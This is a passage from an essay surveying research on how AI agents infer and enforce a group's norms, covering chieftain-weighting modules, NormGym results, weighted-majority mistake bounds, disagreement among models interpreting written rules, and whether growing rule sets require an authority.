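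An agent's title is a poor guide to whether a group obeys it. *Belief in Authority* (2026) reports that agents running on the language model GPT-4o moved towards the opinions of agents with authoritative roles when those agents took a definite position. The researchers add that separating the effect of the role from the effect of what the agent said would require a controlled experiment. Where ordinary members punish violations, a chieftain has authority only if those members act on its rulings. A newcomer can learn which chieftain the group obeys by comparing each one's rulings with what the members criticise or penalise.

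### A newcomer among chieftains

Sarkar and colleagues built an agent to make this comparison and placed it in Skymeadow, a simulated farming community with up to five crops: apples, bananas, peaches, oranges and plums. At the start of each time step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to harvest. The agents then talk and pick fruit. Agents can sanction each other only through spoken criticism, for example for ignoring a chieftain. The established members, or background agents, follow scripted policies. The newcomer runs on GPT-4, and its only instruction on arrival is to be a good citizen.

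The newcomer also has an extra component, the normative module, which works roughly as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes possible actions, such as picking bananas.
2. The module asks whether the community would criticise each action.
3. It asks whether each chieftain would criticise the action.
4. It gives more weight to chieftains whose verdicts match the community's.
5. The agent chooses an action, treating criticism from the chieftains it trusts as a cost.

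Suppose one chieftain calls for apples and another for bananas, and the neighbours criticise anyone who picks bananas. The newcomer then gives less weight to the banana chieftain's next announcement. In the terms of the sanction game, the newcomer is looking for the chieftain whose rulings the others already use to coordinate.

### How many mistakes this should take

The module sets its weights with an algorithm from Littlestone and Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1992). In a standard version, every chieftain starts with a weight of 1. Each chieftain's rule implies a prediction about whether members will criticise a given act, and the newcomer adopts the prediction with more total weight. When the newcomer learns what the members did, it halves the weight of every chieftain whose rule implied the wrong prediction.

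Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, a set of lecture notes, proves a limit on the number of mistakes. Let *n* be the number of chieftains, *k* the number of wrong predictions by the best of them, and M the number by the newcomer. Whenever the newcomer is wrong, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M mistakes the total is at most n × (3/4)^M. It can't be less than the weight of the best chieftain alone, which is (1/2)^k. Therefore

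(1/2)^k ≤ n × (3/4)^M

and solving for M gives

M ≤ (k + log₂ n) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 × (k + log₂ n)

With five chieftains, one of whom is never wrong, the limit is 2.41 × 2.32, or about 5.6, so the newcomer makes at most five mistakes. With a thousand chieftains, it would make at most 24.

For five chieftains, the true worst case is only three mistakes. The table shows the unluckiest sequence, in which the group obeys chieftain A.

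| | A | B | C | D | E | Pretenders' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| After B, C and D mislead the newcomer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| After B, C and E mislead it | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After B, D and E mislead it, on a tied vote | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

From then on, A has more weight than all the pretenders combined. The proof holds however the pretenders behave. Since weights never rise, a pretender can't gain weight by agreeing with the real authority before contradicting it.

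If the newcomer knew that one chieftain was never wrong, it could drop each of the others after its first error and make at most two mistakes. But it would also drop the real authority the first time a member criticised someone by mistake. Halving the weights allows for such noise, but the newcomer may make more mistakes. With five chieftains, the limit is five mistakes if the obeyed chieftain never appears wrong and ten if it appears wrong twice.

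The method adapts slowly when a group starts obeying a different authority. Suppose two chieftains disagree 20 times while the group obeys the first, and the group then switches to the second. By then the second chieftain's weight has fallen to about one millionth, so the newcomer will make about 20 more mistakes before the weights are equal again. Setting a minimum weight would shorten this delay.

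The proof also requires the newcomer to find out the right answer every time. A newcomer that wrongly expects criticism for picking bananas will avoid them, so it can only learn that nobody minds by watching others. In Sarkar and colleagues' design, the module also relies on GPT-4's judgement of what the community would criticise, and any errors in that judgement affect the weights. They state no mistake bound for their agent.

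### One ignored chieftain, and several rivals

In one experiment, a single chieftain calls for apples, but the background agents all pick a different fruit and criticise anyone who picks apples. With only one background agent, the newcomer with the module still picked apples, and did so more often when it had more kinds of fruit to choose from. Sarkar and colleagues consider this reasonable because the newcomer has only one member's behaviour to weigh against the chieftain's call. With five background agents, it almost stopped picking apples. GPT-4 without the module kept picking a high proportion of apples even when all the background agents picked something else and criticised it.

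The module's success here must have come from the newcomer's separate prediction of what the community would criticise. The mistake bound can't explain it, because a weighted vote with only one candidate always goes to that candidate.

In the other experiment, several chieftains make announcements and the background agents all obey the one that calls for apples. The newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90 per cent of the time, however many chieftains and background agents there were. Without the module, GPT-4 often failed to settle on apples, especially when it had few neighbours to criticise it. The researchers measured behaviour after the newcomer had settled down, which took four to eight time steps.

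A newcomer that picks apples may not have worked out which chieftain the group obeys, because it could do just as well by copying its neighbours, who all pick apples. The altar that always showed red had the same weakness. A better test would have the obeyed chieftain name a different fruit at each time step. The agents choose their fruit at the same time, so the newcomer could no longer work out what to pick from last round's harvest and would have to listen to the right chieftain.

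The researchers also measured only what the newcomer picked, not whom it criticised, so we learn little from the experiment about whether a newcomer that finds the authority goes on to punish the same acts as everyone else. They ran three trials per setting, all with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They told the agents that the community does better when everyone harvests the same fruit, but they didn't model any benefit from doing so. Their claim that the module improves the group's welfare is therefore an assumption.

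Spoken criticism can also be confusing evidence. In one published transcript, four agents repeatedly complain that others are rushing to pick apples and urge them to diversify, as "the elders" taught. The complaints are inaccurate, because hardly anyone picks apples. Despite calling for diversity, the four agents nearly always pick the same fruit as one another, usually bananas. No elders make announcements in the transcript, so the agents seem to have invented a rival authority in conversation.

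### Learning a norm from sanctions alone

Two studies from 2026 use newer models and many more rules, but no chieftains. Both aim to test normative competence, which covers complying with a group's norms and enforcing them, but they measure only compliance.

Wynn and colleagues had a newcomer join two agents that were debating difficult multiple-choice questions. The newcomer answered more accurately when it could read the others' reasoning, but they shared it only if the newcomer's latest message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise they replied "No response." The 48 norms were arbitrary, such as including a check mark or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Over 50 questions, the newcomer gradually moved from watching debates to taking part in them.

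Giving the newcomer a memory of its last ten debates was not enough. Its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent, and even a newcomer running on Claude Sonnet largely failed to follow the norms. The researchers then tested four kinds of added module, each of which rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it:

- **Direct Edit** makes the message resemble those that members send one another.
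- **Infer + Edit** first writes down a rule that would explain the members' messages, then applies it.
- **Contrastive** looks for differences between messages that followed the norm and messages that the group ignored.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps a record of what each member seems to believe and expect.

The modules generally helped, but the results depended heavily on which model they used. On average, modules using Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for those using Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit did best overall, at 61 per cent, although it never states a rule. Small changes in wording could have a large effect. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed a norm of starting with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but followed the equivalent norm for "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time.

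The memory-only newcomer may have failed partly because it didn't know there was a norm to find. Its instructions encourage it to debate and re-establish dialogue if others won't engage, but they don't mention a norm. The modules' instructions tell the model to match the members' messages or to look for a rule. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of knowing what to look for from the benefit of having a method for finding it.

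*NormGym* makes the sanctions easier to see. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café with five to nine background agents and one of 50 hidden norms. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, everyone sees a red X on it, and it loses 20 points, as much as it would earn by completing both of its goals. The researchers then give the newcomer new tasks and hold its belief about the norm fixed. It succeeds only if it completes both goals without a violation. The shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring the norm.

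The table shows success rates in the café, in per cent. In the last column, the researchers told the model the norm.

| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Leave only by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100.0 |
| Procedure (11) | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 84.8 |
| Coordination (16) | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 91.7 |
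| Allocation (11) | Fill the seats from left to right | 30.3 | 48.5 | 84.8 |
| All 50 | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 90.7 |

Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of its goals, so navigation problems rarely caused its failures. Its success rate fell only slightly, to 51.3 per cent, in places it hadn't seen before, such as a bank or a library. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 24.0 per cent of the time in the café, and none of four smaller models exceeded 3.3 per cent. The best human results on a sample of 25 norms averaged 88 per cent, which shows that people can solve the tasks but doesn't show how well a typical person does.

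The researchers also trained reinforcement learners from scratch, with a separate network for each norm. The better of two designs succeeded only 12.7 per cent of the time after a million steps of training. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, these learners completed nearly all their goals in the café. With the penalties, they completed 16 per cent or less and spent over half their time waiting, perhaps because they had learned that standing still was the safest way to avoid punishment.

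### Telling enforced rules from habits

Members of a group share habits as well as rules, and a newcomer needs to know which ones the group enforces. Wynn and colleagues tested this by giving individual background agents habits that nobody enforced, such as including a star. The better a module followed the true norm, the more it also copied the habits. Some modules copied habits more often than they followed the norm, although this comparison is a little unfair because copying any one of several habits counted as copying. In one case, where the norm was to include a lightning-bolt emoji, the module wrote a rule that also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

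The researchers then limited each response to 200 words and gave the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying them would use up much of the limit. They cite research in which preschool children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside. The modules didn't become similarly selective. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. The fall is only indirect evidence of continued copying, because the sonnets may also have made the norm harder to notice.

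*NormGym* reports a better result for a stronger model. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had always succeeded on and gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody penalised. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. Clearer sanctions may have helped, since a red X immediately follows a single move, whereas "No response." could be a reaction to anything in a message. The test also included only norms that the model had already mastered.

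Even strong models infer rules that don't exist. Claude Opus 5 often finished its time in the café with four or more inferred rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a classifier, judged 43 per cent of these rules spurious and another 29 per cent mere repetitions of the task instructions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's planners, which work completely differently, also collected more false rules than true ones.

An announcement by an authority could prevent much of this, because it separates what the group requires from what its members merely happen to do. But it would help only if the newcomer assumed it covered everything the group requires. Otherwise the newcomer might obey the announcement and go on copying the sonnets.

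### Learning from what happens to others

Watching others is the easiest way to check whether a group obeys a particular authority, since every member's actions provide evidence and the newcomer doesn't risk punishment. Current models learn poorly this way. In *NormGym*, their beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching and their own experience.

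In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another social group. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty. It gave up the belief only when it received a penalty for one of its own moves.

How the models receive the evidence may partly explain this. Their prompts state the newcomer's own penalties in words, while the penalties of others appear as marks in the picture. Their memory also holds only the last ten steps in detail, plus up to five earlier steps with penalties. But 173 moves in 56 steps is about three per step, so the ten-step memory would have held around thirty counterexamples at any one time.

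*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that language-model agents readily conform to what they have watched their group do. They favoured their own group after watching its members do so, and favoured the other group after watching their own members favour it. This is consistent with the weakness described above, because an agent can copy a generous neighbour without working out what the group permits. The 173 moves were useful only to an agent that compared them with its belief.

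Training hasn't yet solved the problem. *NormGym* fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and tested it on norms it hadn't seen in training. The best method trained it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the norm. This raised its success rate from zero to 13.7 per cent, but its beliefs still barely changed after it watched others. Its judgements of other agents' actions improved much more, to 84 per cent correct. A punisher needs to judge others' actions correctly, so the low success rate may understate how much such training could help with enforcement.

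### What a published rule would save

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its success rate in the café from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent, closing about five sixths of the gap to a perfect score, and in unfamiliar places from 40.7 to 88.7 per cent. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in inferring the norm rather than following it. If a group published its rules and newcomers trusted them, most of the difficulty should disappear.

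This is indirect evidence, because neither of the 2026 studies includes an authority. The researchers gave the model the correct norm in its instructions, with no competing norms. An agent that reads a notice on a café wall would first have to decide whether the group enforces it. The researchers also ran this comparison with only one model, in a setting where the newcomer never punishes anyone.

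Trusting the wrong notice could be worse than having none. Suppose a newcomer succeeds 90.7 per cent of the time when it follows the right notice and always fails when it follows a wrong one. The newcomer must then pick the right notice at least 49 per cent of the time to do better than the 44.0 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol achieves without notices. If it chose at random among five notices, it would succeed 18 per cent of the time.

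Notices should make the newcomer's task easier even when some are false. Without them, it has to think of the right rule, out of endless possible rules, before it can test it. With five notices, it has five rules to compare with what it sees. The halving rule suits this comparison because it quickly discounts false notices. If one notice had banned moving near other social groups, ten of the 173 unpunished moves would have reduced that notice's weight to about a thousandth.

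It is less clear that language models would make the comparison unaided. One *NormGym* training task resembles a choice among rival notices. The model reads a record of what agents did and which ones were penalised, then picks the true norm from a list. Qwen3-VL-4B chose correctly 16.6 per cent of the time before training and 47.0 per cent afterwards. Larger models may do better, but the researchers did not report results for them on this task. A module that keeps the weights outside the model, as Sarkar and colleagues' does, would at least ensure that the evidence from other agents' actions counts.

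## Whether growing rule sets make an authority necessary

Newcomers in *NormGym* look for one hidden norm at a time, and the altar in the berry field only ever showed one colour. Human communities enforce far more rules, and Wynn and colleagues note that norms can shift within a single episode of repeated interaction. In *Alignment is social*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Hadfield (2025) called this "too hard a problem to solve if you don't have normative infrastructure", especially when many of the rules are silly. She made this claim while describing the altar project and did not give a number of rules or a result.

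A testable version of the claim is that an authority lets agents keep agreeing about what to punish when the number of rules, their rate of change or the turnover of members is too high for agents that learn from sanctions alone to do so.

"Authority" also needs a narrow definition. In her talk, Hadfield counts discussion around a campfire as an institution once it settles into a predictable pattern. By that definition, every group with shared norms already has an institution, so the claim that growing rule sets make an authority necessary is trivially true. The claim is informative only if "authority" means something members can identify, such as a council, a court or a posted list.

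### The arithmetic of many rules

The figures in this table are the author's own arithmetic, not results from any experiment.

| Number of rules | Chance that two agents agree on every rule | Average number of sanctions before each rule has come up once | Share of the rules that an average member knows, with change and turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 29 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.006 | 519 | 91% |
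| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 7,485 | 50% |

If two agents agree on each rule independently with probability 0.95, as in the second column, they agree on all *k* rules with probability 0.95^k. This makes disagreement look like a bigger problem than it is, because the agents still agree about 95 per cent of individual cases however many rules there are, and the nine punishers needed each of the others to join with a probability of only about 0.63. Agreement on every rule matters mainly when a single mismatch does lasting damage, as it can among Hadfield and Weingast's buyers.

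The third column assumes that each sanction concerns one of *m* equally likely rules. The average wait to see them all is

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

Much of the wait to see every rule enforced is for the last few. With 100 rules, an agent sees 95 enforced after about 290 sanctions, then needs another 228 to see the remaining five. Some rules come up less often than others, which lengthens the wait, and one sanction may not be enough to show an agent what the rule is.

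High compliance slows learning further because newcomers see fewer sanctions. If one act in 20 breaks a rule and every violation is sanctioned, it takes about 10,400 acts to produce 519 sanctions. If only one act in 1,000 breaks a rule, it takes about 519,000. Agents can also learn by watching others comply, though Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's planners learned many false rules that way.

Even so, a patient agent would eventually learn a fixed set of rules. Change and turnover are a more serious problem, because they destroy knowledge as agents acquire it. Let λ be the chance, per sanction, that a given rule changes, and μ the chance that a given member leaves and a novice takes its place. In the long run, an average member knows a share of the rules equal to

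1 / (1 + m(λ + μ))

The last column of the table uses λ + μ = 0.001. A member knows a rule if they have seen it enforced since it last changed and since they arrived. With 1,000 rules, members know half of them on average, however long the group has existed.

This is the best support for the claim from simple arithmetic, but it assumes that the total rate of sanctions stays fixed as rules are added, so each new rule reduces the evidence about the old ones. If new rules bring their own violations and sanctions, a member sees each old rule enforced as often as before.

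### What the 2026 research agenda argues

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell give a historical version of the claim in the research agenda published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that small bands of foragers settled what was acceptable through discussion, mockery and criticism. As societies grew, members differed more in what they did and believed, which produced ambiguities, gaps and conflicts. The result was a "demand for law", meaning for an identifiable body that could settle such questions.

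In this account, diversity creates at least as much pressure for an authority as the number of rules does. The agenda gives no size at which informal methods fail, and it includes no experiment. People may want an authority because it is quicker or fairer, so a demand for law doesn't show that groups without it would collapse.

The agenda also argues that rules are always incomplete. A retailer might tell its AI agent to avoid suppliers that don't pay their taxes. The agent then has to decide whether to avoid a supplier that many people on social media have accused, or that a lower court has found guilty. Adding more rules would answer some of these questions but raise others. If so, even a small set of rules may need an authority to decide how they apply.

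According to a brief remark in the agenda, a newcomer that can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished will always fall somewhat short of an agent that already knows the rules. If learning each rule takes away 10 points, as a second zap does in the berry game, learning 100 rules takes away 1,000. Agents that trusted a list of the rules would avoid that loss.

The authors propose several digital institutions to help:

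- **Certificate authorities** currently vouch for the identity of websites. They could also certify that an AI agent meets certain standards of behaviour, and revoke the certificate if it stops doing so.
- **Reputation networks** would record how agents have behaved in past transactions, so that others could refuse to deal with offenders.
- **Hash registries** store digital fingerprints of known child abuse images so that platforms can block them. Similar registries could cover other material that a community prohibits.
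- **Model Specification Institutions** would be new bodies in which citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries maintain a document of standards. They would also produce training examples and answer agents' questions about particular cases, using either a human jury or a prediction of what a jury would decide.

A service that answers questions would suit a large rule set, because an agent would need only the ruling on its current case. But the agenda describes no prototype or test of any of these proposals. Reputation networks don't need an authority in the narrow sense, since they can work from participants' own ratings, much as Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers worked from a public record of zaps.

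### Rules that follow from principles

Agents may not need to learn rules one at a time. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that many rules are stored answers to more general questions, such as what would happen if everyone acted this way, or what the people affected would agree to if they could bargain. An agent that understands the question behind a rule can work out when the rule no longer applies. For example, it could recognize that an "emergency vehicles only" sign may not matter once the emergency is over.

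Learning principles instead of separate rules could greatly reduce the number of sanctions an agent needs to see. Suppose that 100 rules follow from five principles that come up equally often. An agent that can recognise a principle from one example needs about 11 sanctions to see all five, compared with about 519 to see all 100 rules enforced separately. If 20 of the 100 rules are arbitrary, however, the agent would still need about 360 sanctions to see all 20 enforced, because no principle predicts them.

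Arbitrary rules can matter a great deal to the people who keep them. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) describes the arrows of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. The men use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow and carry far more arrows than they shoot. One man makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. An agent that designed arrows based only on their purpose would probably break the same rules.

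Principles also leave more to judgment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes this trade-off in the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models: clear rules are predictable but fail to anticipate every situation, while judgment can adapt to new ones. A few principles are easier to learn than many rules, but agents may adapt them differently, which can make it harder for punishers to agree on individual cases.

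### Readers who disagree about a written rule

A written list spares agents from inferring the rules. A list that everyone treats as decisive is already a shared authority, though it only states rules. Agents need someone to judge cases only if they interpret the list differently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives a standard legal example, whether a ban on vehicles in a park applies to an ambulance.

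Language models disagree fairly often about whether a response follows a rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including one that required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

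Unanimity is a demanding standard, so these figures understate how often each model reaches the prevailing verdict. If each model independently reaches it 87 per cent of the time, all five will agree in only half of the cases. At 68 per cent, all five will agree in 15 per cent of cases.

Suppose that the nine punishers disagree at these rates, and that half of the acts they see are violations. When an agent classifies an act as punishable, the chance that enough others will join it in punishing is 0.86 under the milder disagreement and 0.55 under the more severe disagreement. An agent gains from punishing only if that chance is above two thirds. On these assumptions, punishers could enforce a moderately vague rule without a judge, but not the vaguest rules in He and colleagues' test.

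Studies of more capable models find similar disagreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Their agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each verdict was a simple yes or no, two models agreed about 72 per cent of the time. The researchers checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the specification, not carelessness. These models are now more than a year old, and a stress test may overstate how much they would disagree about ordinary cases.

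In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) cite a similar figure, from a finding that different models applying the same constitution agree only 73 per cent of the time. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) concludes that a principle's meaning depends partly on the model that applies it.

Agents could reduce disagreement about rules without sending each case to a judge, by sharing a method of interpretation or improving the text. He and colleagues took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and told their five models how to interpret them, using 12 strategies based on those that judges use, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose. The models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instruction. Many of the strategies increased agreement on some rules, but only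 a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. The researchers also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules, which made judgments significantly more consistent. Somebody would still have to choose the method of interpretation or approve the new wording.

Dong and colleagues propose a score that could help a group find the rules most in need of attention. They ask a range of people, or models playing different people, whether a rule permits each of several acts. If *x* is the average answer for an act, from 0 for no to 1 for yes, the score is

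4x(1 − x)

An act's score is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split scores 0.64. The rule's overall score is the average over all the acts.

Dong and colleagues studied two large public discussions and found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. They were testing the idea that vagueness makes compromise easier, which people sometimes use to defend vague rules.

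If the judge were a language model, everyone would have to consult the same one in the same way. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' judgments about the ordinary meaning of legal terms varied with the type and size of the model and with how the researchers phrased the question. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that using a model to find a term's ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Coordination needs neither assumption, because punishers can act together on a debatable ruling about the ambulance as long as they all receive the same one.

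### How extra rules can help

The earlier arithmetic counted each new rule as one more thing to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model in which extra rules, even silly ones, help a group.

Each member of the group is either a punisher or a non-punisher. Members know all the rules but don't know what share of the others are punishers. In each interaction, two members, a potential victim and a bystander, meet an outsider who may break a rule. The outsider obeys if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when it doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points. Punishers also lose a small number of points, *c*, in every interaction for signaling that they will punish. Any member can leave the group for good and receive 0 from then on.

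Leaving aside the signalling cost, staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. A member that has counted α punishers and β non-punishers puts their share at

α / (α + β)

Interactions governed by silly rules let members add to these counts without risking a loss as victims. The density, *d*, is the share of interactions that silly rules govern. If *d* is 0.9, one interaction in ten is important. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when signalling is free, members' loss from not knowing the share of punishers approaches zero as *d* approaches 1.

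They then simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings. The members in the table start by estimating that 60 per cent are punishers, but they differ in how much evidence they think they have.

| Starting counts (punishers : non-punishers) | True share of punishers | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| 30 : 20 | 60% | Groups shrink or collapse if signalling is costly |
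| 1.2 : 0.8 | 60% | Groups survive better if signalling is cheap |
| 1.2 : 0.8 | 40% | Groups collapse sooner if signalling is cheap |

Members with counts of 30 and 20 have little left to learn, so silly rules only make them lose points. When 60 per cent of members are punishers, a member gains 0.1 points per important interaction on average, because it is the victim half the time and gains 0.2 when it is. At a density of 0.9, a punisher signals ten times for each important interaction. It therefore loses 0.2 points if *c* is 0.02, twice what it gains, but only 0.005 if *c* is 0.0005.

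After meeting a single non-punisher, a member with counts of 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers lowers its estimate of the share of punishers from 60 to 40 per cent, whereas a member with counts of 30 and 20 lowers it only to 59. With few silly rules, members may therefore leave a good group after a little bad luck. When the density of silly rules was 0.9 and signals took few points from members, about three quarters of groups survived 250 periods, each long enough for one important interaction, and had about 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. Where only 40 per cent of members were punishers, staying lost members points, so faster collapse was an advantage.

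*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) explains that the same idea lies behind the taboo on harmless berries. But its model is weak evidence that groups can manage many rules without an authority, because the rules are common knowledge among the group's members from the start. Nobody has to announce the rules, and members only have to learn who enforces them.

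Another assumption of the model is that punishers enforce every rule, so a member that sees another enforce a dress code can infer that the enforcer will also punish theft. If agents chose which rules to enforce, seeing one enforce an extra rule would reveal less about whether it enforces the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that silly interactions are added to important ones without displacing them, whereas the table of 10, 100 and 1,000 rules is based on a fixed flow of sanctions. The two sets of calculations reach different conclusions partly because of these assumptions, and neither provides evidence about which assumption is more realistic.

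If anything, the model suggests a large rule set and an authority might work well together. Once an authority has made the rules known, members could use frequent minor cases to check whether others still enforce its rulings.

### Designing the rules in advance

A designer could try to avoid the problem by working out a compatible set of rules before the agents start. The computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this approach in the 1990s and called such rules social laws. A social law restricts what agents may do so that each can pursue its own goals without interference or negotiation.

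*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to settings where actions have uncertain results. In its simplest example, two agents stand in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid and each wants to reach the other's corner. If they meet, both get nothing. They can cross safely under a law that everyone must move clockwise or under a law that everyone must move anticlockwise. But they collide if each follows a different law, so they still need something to select one.

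To compare laws, Fernandez and colleagues calculate

α = the lowest value of F_i / E_i for any agent *i*

where E_i is what the agent would earn if the others did nothing, and F_i is the least it might earn when every agent plans as though the others did nothing. An α of 1 means that the agents never get in one another's way. In a longer grid where agents swap corners, α was low without a law. It rose to 1 with a law that made agents move clockwise and change rows only at the end of the grid, provided that their moves never failed.

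The researchers also tested a law that agents must move slowly, which prevents them from slipping into the wrong square. When fast moves were unreliable, the law helped agents travelling in opposite directions in separate lanes. When agents swapped corners, it helped only on small grids and only if the clockwise law was also in force. Without the clockwise law, it only slowed them down. The value of a rule can therefore depend on which other rules are in force. A designer checking every pair of rules would have to check 45 pairs for 10 rules and 4,950 for 100.

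Finding good laws is harder than checking them. If a law is any set of banned moves between neighbouring squares, a two-by-two grid has 256 possible laws and a two-by-ten grid has about 72 quadrillion. Fernandez and colleagues check laws written by people and leave automated search for laws to future work. They experiment with two agents and assume that both obey.

Designing rules in advance still requires a shared authority, because the designer is one. It could remove the need for a permanent authority if the designer anticipated every important case and conditions stayed the same. This becomes less realistic the more often the rules need to change.

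### What would count as necessity

No published experiment seems to have varied the number of rules both with and without an authority. Köster and colleagues, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, varied it without an authority, but used no more than five rules. In the studies with dozens of norms, newcomers faced one norm at a time.

A test should measure how often agents agree about individual acts, including acts they haven't seen before. Requiring agreement on every rule would be too strict, since a group can enforce most of its rules while disagreeing about a few. The threshold should be the level of agreement at which punishment becomes worthwhile. For the nine punishers, each of the others must know a rule and act on it with a probability of at least 0.63.

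Combining that figure with the formula for change and turnover gives a rough example of a limit:

m = (1/0.63 − 1) / (λ + μ)

With λ + μ at 0.001, the limit is a little under 600 rules, assuming that members learn independently and always punish violations of the rules they know. If better compliance made sanctions ten times rarer while rules and members changed at the same pace, the limit would fall to a little under 60. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the limit depends on how much agents see and how fast their knowledge goes out of date.

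An experiment could train groups with 1, 10, 30 and 100 rules, replacing some rules and members during training. Some groups would learn from sanctions they witnessed, some from a full public record of sanctions, some from a posted list of rules, and some from a posted list and a judge for doubtful cases. The public record is an important comparison because an authority isn't necessary if better information about ordinary sanctions works as well. The experiment should also include one version in which extra rules bring extra sanctions and another in which the number of sanctions stays fixed.

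An authority would be useful but not necessary if groups without one still reached the required level, only later than groups with one. The evidence would suggest an authority is necessary if groups without one stopped improving below that level, however long they trained, while groups with one passed it. Even then, the result would apply only to those learners, since a better way of learning from sanctions might allow groups without an authority to improve further.

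## Whether the authority must also do the punishing

Even with a list of rules and a judge for doubtful cases, the agents still have to do the punishing. As the nine-punisher example showed, each agent may leave this work to the others when everyone shares the benefit. One remedy is to ensure that each agent gains by enforcing the judge's decisions. Another is for the authority to enforce its own decisions, which spares the agents the work but gives the authority a power it can misuse.

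### A judge who cannot collect

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows how a judge who cannot enforce payment can still keep traders honest. The paper draws on the law merchant, the commercial code that private judges applied in medieval Europe. These judges could award damages, but they could do little to make a merchant pay once he had gone home to a distant city.

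In the model, two traders meet, trade once and never meet again. If both are honest, each earns 1. A trader that cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything, which can also stand for not trading. Nobody else sees what happened, so without an institution everyone cheats. The model therefore adds a judge who keeps records. Each meeting then runs as follows:

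1. Each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether its partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two traders trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader that asked in step 1 and was cheated may appeal, at a cost of C.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheater to pay J. Paying costs the cheater f(J), which can exceed J because assets may lose value in the transfer.
5. The cheater pays or refuses, and the judge records any refusal.

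Traders deal honestly only if both have asked and both have clean records. This is an equilibrium for some judgment J when

(1 − Q) × γ / (1 − γ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

where γ is again the discount factor. The left side is what a trader can expect to earn in future if its record stays clean. If paying cost more than that, a cheater would leave the market instead. The right side requires that paying cost at least as much as cheating gained, and that the award at least cover the victim's appeal.

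In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, a cheater earns 7, asking costs one third, an appeal costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. Paying must therefore cost the cheater at least 6, of which the victim receives 3. The article lists 6 as the judgment itself, but the example meets the condition only if 6 is the cheater's cost. With γ at 0.9, future trade is worth 6, which is just enough for the system to work. With γ at 0.8, it is worth only 2.7, and no judgment large enough to deter cheating would be paid.

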